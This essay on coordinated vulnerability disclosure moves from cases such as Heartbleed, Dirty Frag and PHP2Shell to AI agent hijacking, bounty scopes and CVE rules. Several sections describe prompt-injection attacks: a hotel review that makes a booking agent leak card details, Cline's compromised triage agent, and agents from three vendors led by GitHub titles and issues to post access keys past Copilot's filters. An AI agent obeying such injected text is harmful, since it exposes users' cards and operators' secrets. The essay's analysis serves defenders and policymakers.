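Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. It let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. A Google researcher reported it to the OpenSSL project on 1 April 2014, and a few infrastructure companies, including Cloudflare and Akamai, learned of it early and repaired their systems. Then the Finnish company Codenomicon found the same flaw independently. OpenSSL's developers decided the flaw was unlikely to stay secret and published on 7 April, earlier than planned. Amazon and Yahoo learned of it only from the public announcement.

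Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in processors that let one program read another's data. Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and the companies planned the announcement for 9 January 2018. Large cloud companies and makers of operating systems spent the months before it preparing updates. Outsiders noticed odd changes in the public code of Linux and began to guess the reason, so the companies published on 3 January. Several smaller cloud providers had not been told. CERT/CC, which had not been told either, advised people in its first notice to replace their processors.

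Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component inside a vast number of Java programs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a short piece of text. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation on 24 November 2021, and by 9 December working attack code was public. The makers of thousands of products containing Log4j had no warning. Apache couldn't have warned them all, because nobody had a list of them and many didn't know they were using it.

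### Dirty Frag

Dirty Frag is a pair of Linux flaws that together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately told the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, about both flaws on 29 and 30 April 2026, and sent patches to the kernel's networking mailing list. It also reports that on 7 May Kim gave the details and a working exploit to a private list for Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users. Kim's timeline, copied into the Hacker News discussion *Dirtyfrag* started by the user flipped, records a five-day embargo and an agreement that Kim would publish everything if an outsider published the exploit first.

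An outsider published an exploit for one of the flaws the same day. Kim then released the rest with the distributions' consent. Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others had no fix to offer, and one of the two flaws had no patch in the kernel itself. Administrators could only switch off the affected parts of the system, which might break other software.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* attributes the embargo's early end to third parties who had independently discovered the same class of flaw, rather than to a leak from one of the distributions. SiCk (2026), who wrote one public exploit, gave a different explanation in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, telling a security mailing list that the exploit came from reading a public fix, which another researcher had already described as resembling a serious Linux flaw from the week before. SiCk had no contact with anyone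 under the embargo, didn't know the 12 May date, and apologised to Kim. Sam James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, welcomed the correction and remarked on how quickly people now get from fixes to exploits.

SiCk could vouch for only one of the exploits in circulation. But if the account is right, the embargo failed because the patches had been on a public list for about a week before the distributions were told in confidence, not because any recipient broke it.

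Hosted AI products are less exposed to this problem. When a model developer retrains a model or adds a filter on its own servers, attackers have no public patch to read. Open-source agents such as Cline are as exposed as Linux, because their makers repair them in public.

The harm from the early release is uncertain. The Decoder reports that Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Help Net Security quotes a more cautious statement that Microsoft had seen limited activity, which might have involved either Dirty Frag or the earlier flaw.

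### PHP2Shell and its hundred vendors

A much larger group kept a secret in autumn 2026. By October, close to 100 vendors were preparing fixes under embargo for two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, according to Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). The foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says the flaws could let an attacker without an account run code on a server. They drew serious attention in August, after an outside review by AI companies, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

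The vendors planned to publish on 22 October. According to The Hacker News' *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws* (2026), details leaked on the 20th, and the PHP team moved the release to 14:00 UTC on the 21st. Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, published its own fixed versions at 07:41 that morning.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended this by saying that other vendors in the group had confirmed attacks. Adermann replied that they had seen only probing and attempted attacks, none confirmed as successful. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, which fits either account, since an attempt may fail. Lorenc also says he told the group immediately, but Adermann says Chainguard acted without any communication with the PHP team.

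Both sides accepted that attacks could end the embargo. In its announcement, quoted by Redmond (2026) in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, the PHP team reserved the right to release early if details became public or there was evidence of active exploitation. The two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence and whether one vendor could decide for the rest. Barnes thinks Chainguard was wrong, because someone is always probing and an embargo that ends at the first probe is worthless. He also points out that the six hours Chainguard gained harmed the vendors who had waited.

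Even so, this embargo did much more good than the one for Dirty Frag. It failed near the end, when PHP's fixes were almost ready to release, although some distributors were still packaging them.

According to Lorenc's timeline, a researcher told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night, before getting any details, Chainguard found the same issue using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. So a finder who only asks a company for a secure contact about "a problem in your booking agent" may reveal more than they intend.

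### FIRST, CERT/CC and Vultron

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, published guidelines for multi-party disclosure in 2017 and revised them in 2020, after Meltdown and Spectre. FIRST advises companies to build contacts with suppliers and customers before an emergency, use a coordinator when a case gets too large to manage directly, and prepare to respond quickly if the news comes out early.

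CERT/CC's guide to coordinated disclosure distinguishes two situations. If several vendors have each made the same mistake in their own code, they can all fix it at the same time. If they all use one faulty component, as with Log4Shell, its maker has to fix it before they can pass the fix on. Many agent products also rely on one model, but after a hijack the booking company can restrict its agent's access to card details without waiting for the model developer to finish retraining. That is a reason to tell them both at the start.

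Vultron, a protocol that Allen Householder of CERT/CC published in 2022, turns such advice into formal steps. Each participant tracks its own handling of the report, the status of the embargo, and the state of the case, such as whether a fix exists and whether the public knows about the flaw. Any participant can propose an embargo or a new end date, and the others can accept or refuse. The embargo ends if the flaw or an exploit becomes public, or if someone sees attacks.

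Under that last rule, an embargo on the hostile hotel review would be hard to justify, because a stranger is already using it. A text that a researcher wrote in a laboratory could still be embargoed. Vultron wouldn't have settled the PHP dispute, though, because people would still have had to agree on whether probing was an attack. The rules are also voluntary, and a vendor that breaks them mainly risks not being notified next time.

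### The chance of a leak

Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* recipients keep the secret is 0.99^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That chance is about 5% with five recipients, first passes 50% with 69, and reaches about 63% with 100.

The 1% figure is an assumption, and some recipients are more likely to leak than others. If 99 companies each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one careless company has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one leaks is about 28%. Without the careless company, it is about 9%. Choosing recipients well can therefore matter more than keeping the list short.

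A popular model may have 1,000 deployers. If each has a 1% chance of leaking, a leak is almost certain. If each has a 0.1% chance, the overall chance of a leak is 63%. To keep the overall chance below 10%, each deployer's chance would have to be less than about 1 in 9,500. That would be hard for a small deployer, such as a travel company with twelve employees, to achieve.

Telling every deployer can still protect far more customers than telling a few, even if the secret will probably get out. Suppose the developer has 100 deployers with equal numbers of customers, each one told has an independent 1% chance of leaking, and any leak spoils the head start for everyone. Telling *n* of them then protects the customers of *n* × 0.99^*n* deployers on average, which is 4.8 with five recipients and 36.6 with all 100.

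The answer reverses if five large deployers have 70% of the customers. Telling only those five protects about 67% of customers on average, compared with 37% for telling all 100. This supports telling big companies first, as happened with Heartbleed, but customers of the smaller companies get no head start. Neither calculation includes the damage attackers could do after a leak. If that damage would be severe and repairs would take months, a developer has more reason to keep the list short.

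Secrecy also protects less when outsiders are likely to find the flaw themselves. According to The Decoder, the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let shoppers at an online store pay nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In the Dirty Frag case, a second researcher reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim. If there is a 30% chance that an outsider will publish during the embargo, the total chance of early exposure is about 33% with five recipients and 74% with 100. Going from five recipients to 100 then raises the risk by 41 percentage points, compared with 58 if there were no chance of an outsider publishing.

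Some open-source maintainers have concluded from such cases that confidential warnings are no longer worthwhile. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who is tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivially discoverable by others, and adds that other maintainers seem to agree. Willy Tarreau (2026) argues that embargoes now work against security because they leave users exposed to anyone else who finds the same problem. He releases fixes immediately and omits unneeded details from the descriptions.

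This causes problems for people downstream. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) quotes a reply from Yves-Alexis Perez, who says that those who build on others' code don't have time to examine every change and miss security fixes without a warning. Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman gives a further reason for the kernel team's silence in a comment quoted in *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions*. He explains that if the team gave anyone advance notice, it would have to tell everyone about everything.

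The developer of a hosted model can do something similar with better results. It can add a filter on its own servers and partly protect all 1,000 deployers before telling any of them. But a deployer who hasn't been told has no reason to remove an unnecessary permission, and the filter doesn't protect people who run downloaded copies of the model.

### One report for many companies

Coordinators have already handled some AI-related flaws. One of these, LeftoverLocals, let a program read data that another had left in a graphics processor's memory, including parts of a chatbot's answers. CERT/CC worked with the major graphics-chip makers from September 2023 until the flaw was made public in January 2024. Those makers were easy to list, but it will be harder to list every company with a booking agent. Longpre and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by CERT/CC staff at the Software Engineering Institute,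 write that coordinators have begun to fit AI vulnerabilities into their existing work, but that AI flaw reporting doesn't yet make full use of coordinators. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know coordinators were an option.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, proposed a standard form for AI flaw reports, so that a finder could write one report that any developer could process. It also proposed a disclosure coordination centre to pass reports to everyone affected, including companies whose models share a flaw. It called for developers to adopt broad disclosure programmes and promise legal protection to researchers who act in good faith.

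FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, is a working version of part of this. Their survey of 12 reporting systems shows why finders might want it. Each system uses a different form, with between seven and 53 fields. Only three allow anonymous reports, and eight coordinate to some extent with other organisations. Only CERT/CC and Google's bounty programme ask on their forms whether the finder has published or is about to, although recipients called that critical for deciding what to handle first.

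A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the system doesn't accept. The answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has 30. The software then suggests recipients, and the finder can choose among dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. The software sends each one a copy in a standard machine-readable format. Finders can also download the report and send it themselves. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone looking for unfixed flaws.

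Security researchers tested early versions of the form by filing reports on real flaws they had already found. They ran into ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the developers corrected. These sessions tested whether people could use the form. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work whether the form leads to more reports, faster handling or better coordination, so its effect on repair speed is still unknown.

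Sending a report to 20 companies with one click is convenient, but any of them could leak it. The finder still has to choose recipients carefully and agree on a date with them, or ask CERT/CC to do it. The system's recipients are mostly model developers and public bodies, so the finder would probably still have to write separately to the booking company and the hotel's host.

### What Anthropic's rules allow

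A finder may also have promised not to tell anyone else. In its bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose even the existence of a vulnerability to a third party until it confirms in writing that they may. It also says they are "free to report similar vulnerabilities in other organizations' services" and that it will never try to restrict this.

The two rules work well together for an ordinary software bug, because a bug in Anthropic's code and a similar one in a competitor's are separate bugs. They work less well together when the same text hijacks three companies' agents. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all paid bounties for attacks on their agents, so a finder could well be in this position.

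Suppose a researcher finds that the same text hijacks Anthropic's agent and two competitors' agents. On the most natural reading, the researcher can send each competitor the text and show what it does to that competitor's product, but can't mention that it also hijacks Anthropic's agent. On a stricter reading, the text is a detail of the Anthropic vulnerability, so the researcher can't share it at all. That would make the second rule almost useless for hijacking, since the researcher could hardly report the competitors' flaw without the text that reveals it.

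Even the generous reading makes coordination harder. CERT/CC is a third party, so the researcher can't send it one report naming all three companies until Anthropic agrees. The researcher also can't warn a booking company whose agent runs on Claude, unless they have tested that agent and found a flaw there too. The policy also puts jailbreaks out of scope but doesn't mention prompt injection, so the researcher may be unsure whether these rules apply at all.

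Anthropic's motive is reasonable, because every extra person who knows raises the chance of an attack before the flaw is fixed, and Anthropic can't judge how careful a stranger's contacts are. It also reserves the right to share a report's details with third parties as needed to address the flaw, so it could warn the other parties itself. The policy doesn't promise that it will, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

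A finder can reduce the problem by asking in the first message for written permission to tell named companies and CERT/CC. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but sets no deadline for giving that permission. A finder who doesn't wait for it risks losing legal protection as well as a bounty, because Anthropic's promise not to take legal action covers only research and disclosure that follow the policy. Anthropic could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the policy that lets finders share a hijacking text with other affected companies and a recognised coordinator.

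### Whom to tell first

No order of notification suits every finding, because each one leaves somebody exposed for longer.

| Who hears first | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Can filter or retrain for many products at once | Deployers keep risky permissions, and other developers' customers stay exposed |
| Deployers | Can cut off card details or email within hours | The list is long and incomplete, and a leak is likely |
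| Content owner or host | Can remove the text for every agent | May alert an attacker who owns the page, and does nothing about weak agents |
| Coordinator | Can contact competitors and set one date | Adds a step, and bounty rules may forbid it |
| All of them together | Gives everyone the same head start | Has the highest chance of a leak |

As with publication, much depends on whether an attacker already has the text. If it is on a live page, as in the hotel case, keeping it secret offers little protection. The finder should save a copy and, on the same day, contact the host and any booking company known to be affected, then send the text to the major model developers. Waiting for all of them to agree on a date would give the attacker more time.

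If a researcher wrote the text and nobody else is known to have it, it makes sense to notify people more slowly, in stages. The affected model developers and a coordinator should hear first, followed by the deployers whose agents can do the most damage. Smaller deployers can be told which permission to remove without being shown the text. They may still guess what the attack is, as Chainguard did with PHP, but by then the developers should have had time to add a filter.

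In either case, the booking company can warn the traveller at once, because the warning needn't explain how the attack worked.

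## Whether companies act on reports and warn their users

Telling the right company achieves little if it doesn't act on the report. Adnan Khan reported the weakness in Cline's bug-sorting agent to Cline, which ran the agent and could remove it, but he waited more than five weeks without an answer.

A discussion of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* quotes Khan's timeline of his attempts to reach Cline. On 1 January 2026 he used the private reporting form on Cline's GitHub project and emailed the company's security address. He emailed again on 8 January, sent Cline's chief executive a direct message on 18 January, and emailed the security address once more on 7 February, two days before he published.

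Bargury's investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, dates the intruder's bug report to 27 January, 26 days after Khan's first message. Cline's eventual repair took about half an hour, so a reply in the first three weeks would probably have kept the intruder out. The weakness may have looked minor because the agent could directly expose only one secret, Cline's key for Anthropic's service. Khan explains that the real danger was what an attacker could reach from there. A hurried reader could have missed that, though there is no evidence that anyone at Cline read the report.

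Cline dealt more quickly with the tampered version of its software. According to Rizwan's *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, Cline replaced the version and revoked the stolen credential within about eight hours, and its code editor extensions were unaffected. Two days after the attack, users could look up the bad version in the GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026).

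Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the incident's overall impact was low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the package didn't start its background service. But Bargury objected to Cline's low severity rating, pointing to what the intruder could have done with the power to release software in Cline's name. A company deciding how fast to answer a report needs to consider what an intruder could do, since it can't know who else has found the flaw.

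### Which companies accept reports

Cline had a form and an address for reports, but Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found no channel for reporting flaws to 96 of 264 AI vendors (36%), not even an email address. They drew the vendors from product lists kept by the research firm Gartner, then searched the vendors' websites, the main bug bounty platforms and a standard file that many websites use for security contacts.

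About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, and another 16% accepted reports without paying. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Model developers did best, as about half mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel for reports. Among makers of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no such channel.

Piao and colleagues report that prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time, but that percentage covers only the 14 times a policy mentioned it, 10 of which put it in scope. If each mention came from a different vendor, the ten vendors that accepted such reports were about 21% of the vendors that mentioned AI and less than 4% of all vendors in the sample.

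The true share is probably higher, because a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. The policy for the coding tool Cursor doesn't mention AI, for example, but Cursor has fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Vendors were also much more willing to accept a flaw described by its result. Improper access to data was in scope in all nine mentions, and unauthorised actions were in scope in all eight. Someone reporting the hotel case would therefore do better to describe the leaked card details, as Thacker recommends, than the hostile review.

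Among vendors that excluded some kinds of AI flaw, eight wanted more evidence of impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five objected that the result wasn't reproducible. Two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't directly fix such problems. These reasons applied to AI flaws in general, including rude or false answers, so they don't show how vendors would treat a hijack that stole a payment card.

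Travel companies varied as much as other companies in how they treated reports about AI systems. Piao and colleagues put Priceline and Skyscanner among the nine vendors that most actively encouraged such reports, while Tripadvisor's policy made attacks on its AI systems ineligible. Someone with the same evidence about all three companies' agents could expect a reward from Priceline or Skyscanner but a refusal from Tripadvisor.

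The study measured written policies, so Cline would have counted as a company that accepts reports. It also left out businesses that only put a chatbot on their websites, and small travel firms may well do worse than the vendors in the sample. Its policy history calls for some caution because it dates Asana's acceptance of prompt injection to 2020, two years before Willison proposed the name.

Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to its developer or say which AI services they use, so that finders can write to the developer themselves. This would help when several parties are responsible. In the hotel case, the finder could send one report to the booking company and learn from the reply whose model the agent ran on.

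### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pay for

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a bug bounty for safety problems that don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability. The bounty covers text from a third party that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The hijack has to work at least half the time to qualify, and jailbreaks are out of scope.

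The 50% rule makes a report much easier to check. If a repair cuts a hijack's success rate from 50% to 10%, about 20 attempts before the repair and 20 after would usually be enough to show the difference. Showing a fall from 20% to 10% would take about 200 before and 200 after. But OpenAI can automate those attempts, and a hijack that works 20% of the time is still dangerous, because it would succeed about 200 times if 1,000 agents read a page containing it.

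A finder whose hijack works half the time may also miss the threshold by chance, since ten attempts will produce fewer than five successes about 38% of the time. OpenAI doesn't specify how many attempts it makes. It may still reward findings outside its listed categories, case by case, if they show a direct path to harm and a specific remedy.

Press accounts of Google's AI bounty seem to contradict each other about whether prompt injections qualify. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that they are out of scope. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two among Google's examples of qualifying bugs: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

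Both accounts make sense if Google judges an attack by its result. SecurityWeek also reports that Google pays for attacks that change a victim's account or data, or that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. Google groups injections that only affect what the model writes with jailbreaks, which it wants people to report through the product itself. On this reading, a text that makes a Google agent send card details to someone else would qualify for payment, while one that makes it praise a bad hotel probably wouldn't.

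Google managers admitted that the scope of the company's AI bug rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with a feature and need protections around it. Hijacking fits both descriptions, since a company can restrict an agent's payment tool but can't stop the agent from reading text written by strangers.

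The new programme pays up to $20,000 for reporting a way to change a victim's account or data in Google's most important products, and up to $15,000 for reporting a way to extract sensitive data from them. The $30,000 in some headlines presumably includes bonuses.

Anthropic's bug bounty covers its infrastructure and code. Under the May 2026 policy, Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk or arrange for another company to fix a flaw. It pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and it treats flaws in its tools for GitHub's automation service as less important unless they affect a core product.

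A small payment for a documentation change is reasonable if the documentation solves the problem. A warning that a tool is unsafe for strangers' code may protect a new customer who reads it before installing the tool, but it does much less for someone who has already installed it. Under the single-bounty rule, Anthropic could also close separate hijacking reports as duplicates, the problem Thacker describes, unless it treats each missing restriction as a separate cause.

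### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published a set of hijacks that worked on agents from the three largest vendors in this area. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes agents that run inside GitHub Actions, a service that performs automated jobs on software projects. Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code changes for flaws, Gemini CLI Action helps with bug reports and routine coding, and GitHub's Copilot Agent writes code for tasks that a developer assigns to it.

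All three agents read text that outsiders can write, and all had access to valuable secrets. Guan hijacked Claude with text in the title of a proposed code change, Gemini with text in a bug report and its comments, and Copilot with text hidden in a bug report. Each agent posted access keys in the same GitHub project, where the attacker could read them. The Claude and Gemini automations could start without anyone's approval. A developer had to assign the bug report to Copilot, but couldn't see the hidden text.

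Guan found the Claude flaw first and reported it in October 2025. Lyons (2026) writes in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could. In November the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. Guan then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University to test the other agents.

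GitHub was harder to convince and at first closed the Copilot report, calling the problem a known issue and saying it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built defences specifically to prevent this kind of theft. Copilot had three that the other agents lacked: a filter to keep secrets from the commands the agent ran, a scan for secrets in its output, and a restriction on outside connections. The attack got past all of them. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, but still described the weakness as a known limitation of the design.

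| Agent | Bounty | Company's response | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one command and updated the documentation | The agent still had more tools than it needed |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions for the model | The agent's tools stayed the same |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions | GitHub described the exposure as a consequence of the current design |

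These responses were mostly mitigations. After publication, Guan told SecurityWeek that the Claude attack should still work in principle with different text, though he hadn't tried a full bypass of Anthropic's change (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). He wanted Anthropic to allow only the few tools a code reviewer needs.

When Guan published, none of the three companies had issued a CVE record or a public advisory for the flaws. None answered Lyons's questions. Guan told Lyons that some users were still running a vulnerable version and might never learn they were at risk. The Next Web points out that users' security teams also had no record to track.

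Anthropic did add a warning to its documentation, which now states that the tool isn't hardened against prompt injection and is only for reviewing trusted code. The company also recommends a setting that makes a project maintainer approve every outside contributor's job before it runs, which would block the route Guan used. But users have to look for this advice, and those who set the tool up before November have no obvious reason to reread the instructions.

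The companies had some reason to treat the risk as limited. Guan acknowledges that GitHub doesn't normally give secrets to jobs started by code from an outsider's copy of a project. The attack on Claude therefore required looser project settings or an attacker with more access. Copilot runs on GitHub's own machines, so its users had no old version to replace. Neither point explains why Anthropic left existing users to discover the change to its tool for themselves after scoring the flaw at 9.4 out of 10.

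### Faster repairs and a longer backlog

Three reports are too few to show how companies usually behave. HackerOne (2026), a bug bounty platform that handled two of them, drew on 92,194 valid vulnerability reports and found that valid reports of AI flaws had risen by 222% in two years. Across all kinds of flaw, the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62, but the number of valid reports still open rose by 131%.

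The two trends are compatible, because the average includes only the reports that companies have resolved. Suppose a company receives 100 reports and fixes the 60 easy ones in an average of 30 days. Its average stays at 30 days as long as the other 40 remain open. If it fixes those after a year, the average jumps to 164 days, even though the company has not slowed down. A falling average can therefore mean either that companies are getting faster or that they are postponing the difficult cases.

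Hijacking flaws could easily be among those difficult cases, but the published headline figures don't show whether they are. The resolution times cover every sort of software flaw. Among AI reports, the fastest growth HackerOne highlights was in leaked system prompts (a deployer's standing instructions to the model), up 557%, and misinformation, up 455%. Neither category is the same as hijacking. Reports may also have increased because there are more AI products, more people testing them or better testing tools, even if no single product became less safe.

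Counting only valid reports leaves out any that a company wrongly rejects. GitHub's first decision on Guan's Copilot report would probably have excluded it from such a count until he persuaded the company to reopen it. A company can also mark a report "resolved" after blocking a single command, while the agent remains open to a slightly different attack.

HackerOne also has a commercial interest in these numbers. Its web page presents the growing backlog alongside a product for managing repairs, and the rise in AI reports alongside a testing service. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and few others have data on this scale. Better data on hijacking would cover each report from its arrival to a working repair and a warning to users, and would include reports that companies rejected.

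### Who decides on a CVE record

Guan couldn't simply assign CVE numbers to the three flaws. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the first opportunity to assign them goes to the numbering authority whose scope best fits the product, often the product's maker.

Publishing a flaw reduces the maker's control over whether it gets a number, so a finder who wants a record has more leverage after publishing, although publishing may also help attackers. If a flaw is public and the numbering authority refuses to number it or doesn't reply within 72 hours, an organisation that supervises numbering authorities must judge whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must get another authority to issue a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is still private and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability,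 the finder has to go through a dispute process.

The rules don't allow an authority to refuse to number a vulnerability solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. They also recommend numbering a vulnerability whether or not a fix exists, so the lack of a complete fix for prompt injection isn't a good reason to withhold a record. A record is especially appropriate when people other than the maker need to act, as users still running old versions of the Claude and Gemini tools did.

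But the rules don't support a CVE number for every hostile text. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" filter shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability by itself, and neither should behaviour with no effect on security. The authorities already have many vulnerabilities to number. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a forecast of 70,135 new records in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. A record for an agent that could send card details anywhere might help several companies check their own products, but separate records for fifty versions of the hotel review would add nothing useful.

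The rules advise against assigning a vulnerability number to a risk that arises because a user changed a safe default in a way the documentation clearly warns about. Anthropic could argue that this exception covers a project that lets strangers' code run alongside its secrets. The argument would be weaker for users who installed the tool before Anthropic added its warning, because the rules treat unexpected and poorly documented default behaviour as a vulnerability.

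It is harder to decide whether a hijacking flaw needs one number for the model or a separate number for each product built on it. The CVE Program has a general rule for products that rely on another product's functions. If there is a secure way to use those functions, each product that fails to do so gets its own number; otherwise, the products share one. In the hotel case, the booking company could have used the same model securely by withholding the card details until payment, so its agent would get its own number. For an agent that has to judge job applications written by strangers, there may be no secure way to use the model, which would favour a single number for the shared weakness.

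The CVE Program's AI working group thought most issues arose in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, according to minutes of an October 2025 meeting of the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme. The group was drafting guidance on when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE number. The minutes give no count to support "most", but the view fits EchoLeak and Comment and Control, where the companies could have limited the agents' access without retraining a model.

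### AI companies that number their own flaws

OpenAI is already a CVE numbering authority for its own products. Its policy (OpenAI, 2025) commits it to assigning CVE numbers to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, including those that require users to act. It generally won't assign them to flaws on its own servers. The policy doesn't cover jailbreaks or other problems with a model's behaviour.

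Under that policy, a hijacking flaw in a coding tool that people install could get a CVE record, while the same flaw in a browsing agent that OpenAI hosts generally wouldn't. Microsoft has taken a different approach, since EchoLeak and SearchLeak both have records although customers couldn't patch either. Even when customers have nothing to update, they might want to check old activity for signs of theft, which requires knowing about the flaw. OpenAI's approach would be defensible if a record's only purpose were to make people update their software. It also seems to conflict with the rule against refusing a record solely because a product runs in the cloud, though the word "generally" allows exceptions.

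Anthropic became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan (2026) in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. That was three months after Guan published. Anthropic now gets the first chance to issue a number for products within its approved scope. It can therefore publish a record without waiting for anyone else, but it also decides first when a finder wants a record that the company would rather not publish.

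AI companies are finding large numbers of flaws in other people's software. The CVE Program's 2026 *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets participating companies assign CVE numbers to some of these flaws for a six-month trial period. A participant has to tell the software's maker before publishing. If the maker isn't a CNA and nobody else has issued a number, the participant can issue one after 72 hours.

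The pilot doesn't let AI companies check each other's decisions in this way, because a participant can't assign a number to a flaw in a product whose maker is already a numbering authority. If Anthropic found a hijacking flaw in OpenAI's agent, OpenAI would still have the first say on whether it deserved a record. A small company that makes a downloadable agent could have less control over a flaw in its product than OpenAI has over one in its own. A booking agent that runs only on a company's servers fits the pilot poorly, because participants have to identify a product by pointing to a download or a public code repository.

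An authority's right to decide first whether a flaw gets a number is effectively final unless someone uses the rest of the procedure. If the flaw is public, its finder can appeal a refusal to the supervising organisation, and the rules tell authorities to lean towards issuing a number when they can't decide. Authorities have to publish how they assign numbers, so OpenAI and Anthropic could make appeals easier by listing the hijacking reports they declined to number, with a reason for each.

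### A record doesn't tell the traveller about her card

Even a CVE record published quickly would do little for the traveller in the hotel case. She uses the booking company's agent through its website, so she has no version to check and no patch to install. She is also unlikely to read vulnerability databases. If she saw the record, she would learn that the agent had been able to leak card details, but not that it had leaked hers.

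Only the booking company's records can show which customers were affected. Khan waited 39 days before publishing. If the company took that long to answer the finder and kept its records for only 30 days, it could not identify the earliest victims. A slow reply can therefore leave some customers unwarned, even if the company later fixes the problem completely.

Bounty policies govern what a company owes a finder, and CVE rules govern public records, so neither makes the company warn her.

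## How long a finding should stay private

Adnan Khan published the weakness at Cline after 39 days, and he had to decide for himself when to stop waiting. Many finders instead state a disclosure deadline in their first message, which gives the company a reason to begin work at once. The deadline also limits how long people use a product without knowing about a danger its maker knows about. But if the company misses the deadline, attackers learn of a flaw that nobody has fixed.

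### From 45 days to 90

CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October that year it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, even if no patch existed. It still follows this rule. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and that a shorter period "won't realistically help the problem". CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are using a flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

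Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. Its researchers had previously let vendors set the date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). Vendors did much better under the deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. The deadline may not deserve all the credit, because some vendors improved partly by handling Project Zero's reports ahead of reports that had no deadline, which made other finders wait longer.

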